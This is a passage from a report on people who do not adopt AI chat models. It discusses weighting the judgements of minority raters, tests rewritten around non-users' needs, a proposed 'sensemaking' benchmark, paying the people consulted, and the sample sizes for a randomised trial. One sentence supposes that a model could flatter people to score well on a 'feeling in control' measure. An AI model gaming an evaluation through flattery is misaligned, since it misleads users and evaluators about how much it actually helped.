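The first is to give non-adopters' judgements more weight in the data. They suggest "jury learning", an existing method in which researchers choose how much influence each group of raters has. The earlier example of equal weighting showed why this could keep a minority from giving up, but it assumed the minority had supplied enough data to learn from.

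Suppose only 25 of 500 raters have never used a chat model. To give them half of the influence, a developer would have to count each of their judgements 19 times. The combined result would be about as precise as one from 95 equally weighted raters, because so much would depend on 25 people. Those 25 would also be unusual among non-users, since they do paid work online. Recruiting more non-users in person would be slower but would solve both problems.

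The second proposal is to rewrite existing tests around non-adopters' needs. A question-answering test could have a model explain the pension rules for a retired teacher or explain AirDrop, Apple's way of sending files between devices. A test of web agents could include filing taxes with free software or booking a medical appointment, as well as shopping. Such tests would be cheap to run once written, and they would show whether today's models already do these things well.

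The third is a new benchmark for "sensemaking", which means working out what is going on and what to do in an unfamiliar situation. In the paper's example, a person has surgery in a week and needs to change her daily routine until then to avoid pain and injury. The model has to find out about her circumstances, plan with her and teach her what she needs to know. Besides the answer, the benchmark would assess whether she felt in control, understood her situation better and had learned how to handle a similar problem.

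Feeling in control is a weak measure by itself, because a model that flatters people could score well on it. A stricter version would test, without the model, what the person understood, and later give her a second problem to solve. Using human participants makes the benchmark slow, but not necessarily expensive. At $15 an hour, the minimum Zhou and colleagues paid, an hour with 200 people would cost $3,000 in wages.

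Zhou and colleagues have not trained or tested a model in any of these ways, but other experiments have tested parts of the idea. In the autocomplete experiment, giving extra weight to badly served examples helped people retyping African American English. The Argentine researchers tested what people understood after losing their assistant. Neither experiment started from needs that non-adopters had described, so the central claim, that asking non-adopters what they need leads to a model they would use and benefit from, remains untested.

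Zhou and colleagues warn that consultation can become "exploitive", especially when the people consulted already have less power than those asking. A company might spend two hours learning from Teresa how she arranges care for her father, then sell the resulting feature for $20 a month. The company should pay her for the two hours, let her see what it did with her advice, and give her the feature free. She should also be able to say that she would rather it built nothing.

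### A trial that could separate the four views

The four-group trial described earlier gave people lessons and a simpler interface together, so its results could not show which of the two helped. A more informative trial would assign free access, lessons and a redesigned tool at random and independently, creating eight groups that cover every combination from none of the three to all of them. Free access would include a paid account, and lessons would be in person. The redesigned tool would accept speech and reply aloud in the local language, give short answers and handle tasks that non-users had helped to choose.

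The researchers should choose addresses at random and visit the people who live there, because an online panel would miss many of the people who matter most. They should include people who say they aren't interested and compare everyone they made an offer to, whether or not the person accepted, because otherwise the results would describe only people who were willing.

At the start, an experienced helper would try each person's chosen tasks with an ordinary chat model. As in the earlier test, this would separate usability barriers from applicability barriers.

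A year after the lessons end, the researchers would record who still uses a chat model, whether people have finished their tasks with or without it, what they understand without help, and any money or time they have gained or lost. A large rise in use among the group that got no help would support the view that gaps close by themselves. If people had all three kinds of help, saw the tool do their chosen task and still stopped using it, that would be good evidence that they stopped by choice.

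News of the help would spread, as it did in Gallegos's second trial, where 17% of the comparison group got the guidance from fellow students. The researchers should therefore assign whole villages or neighbourhoods either to get lessons or to go without, so that people in the two groups are not neighbours.

This makes the trial large. Suppose 30% of people would keep using a chat model without lessons and 40% with them. If the researchers assigned individuals, they would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 2,800 to detect whether lessons add 10 percentage points more when people also have free access. People in the same place tend to behave alike, so each extra neighbour adds less information. With 20 people in each place and a weak correlation between them (0.05), the 2,800 rises to about 5,500 people in 275 places.
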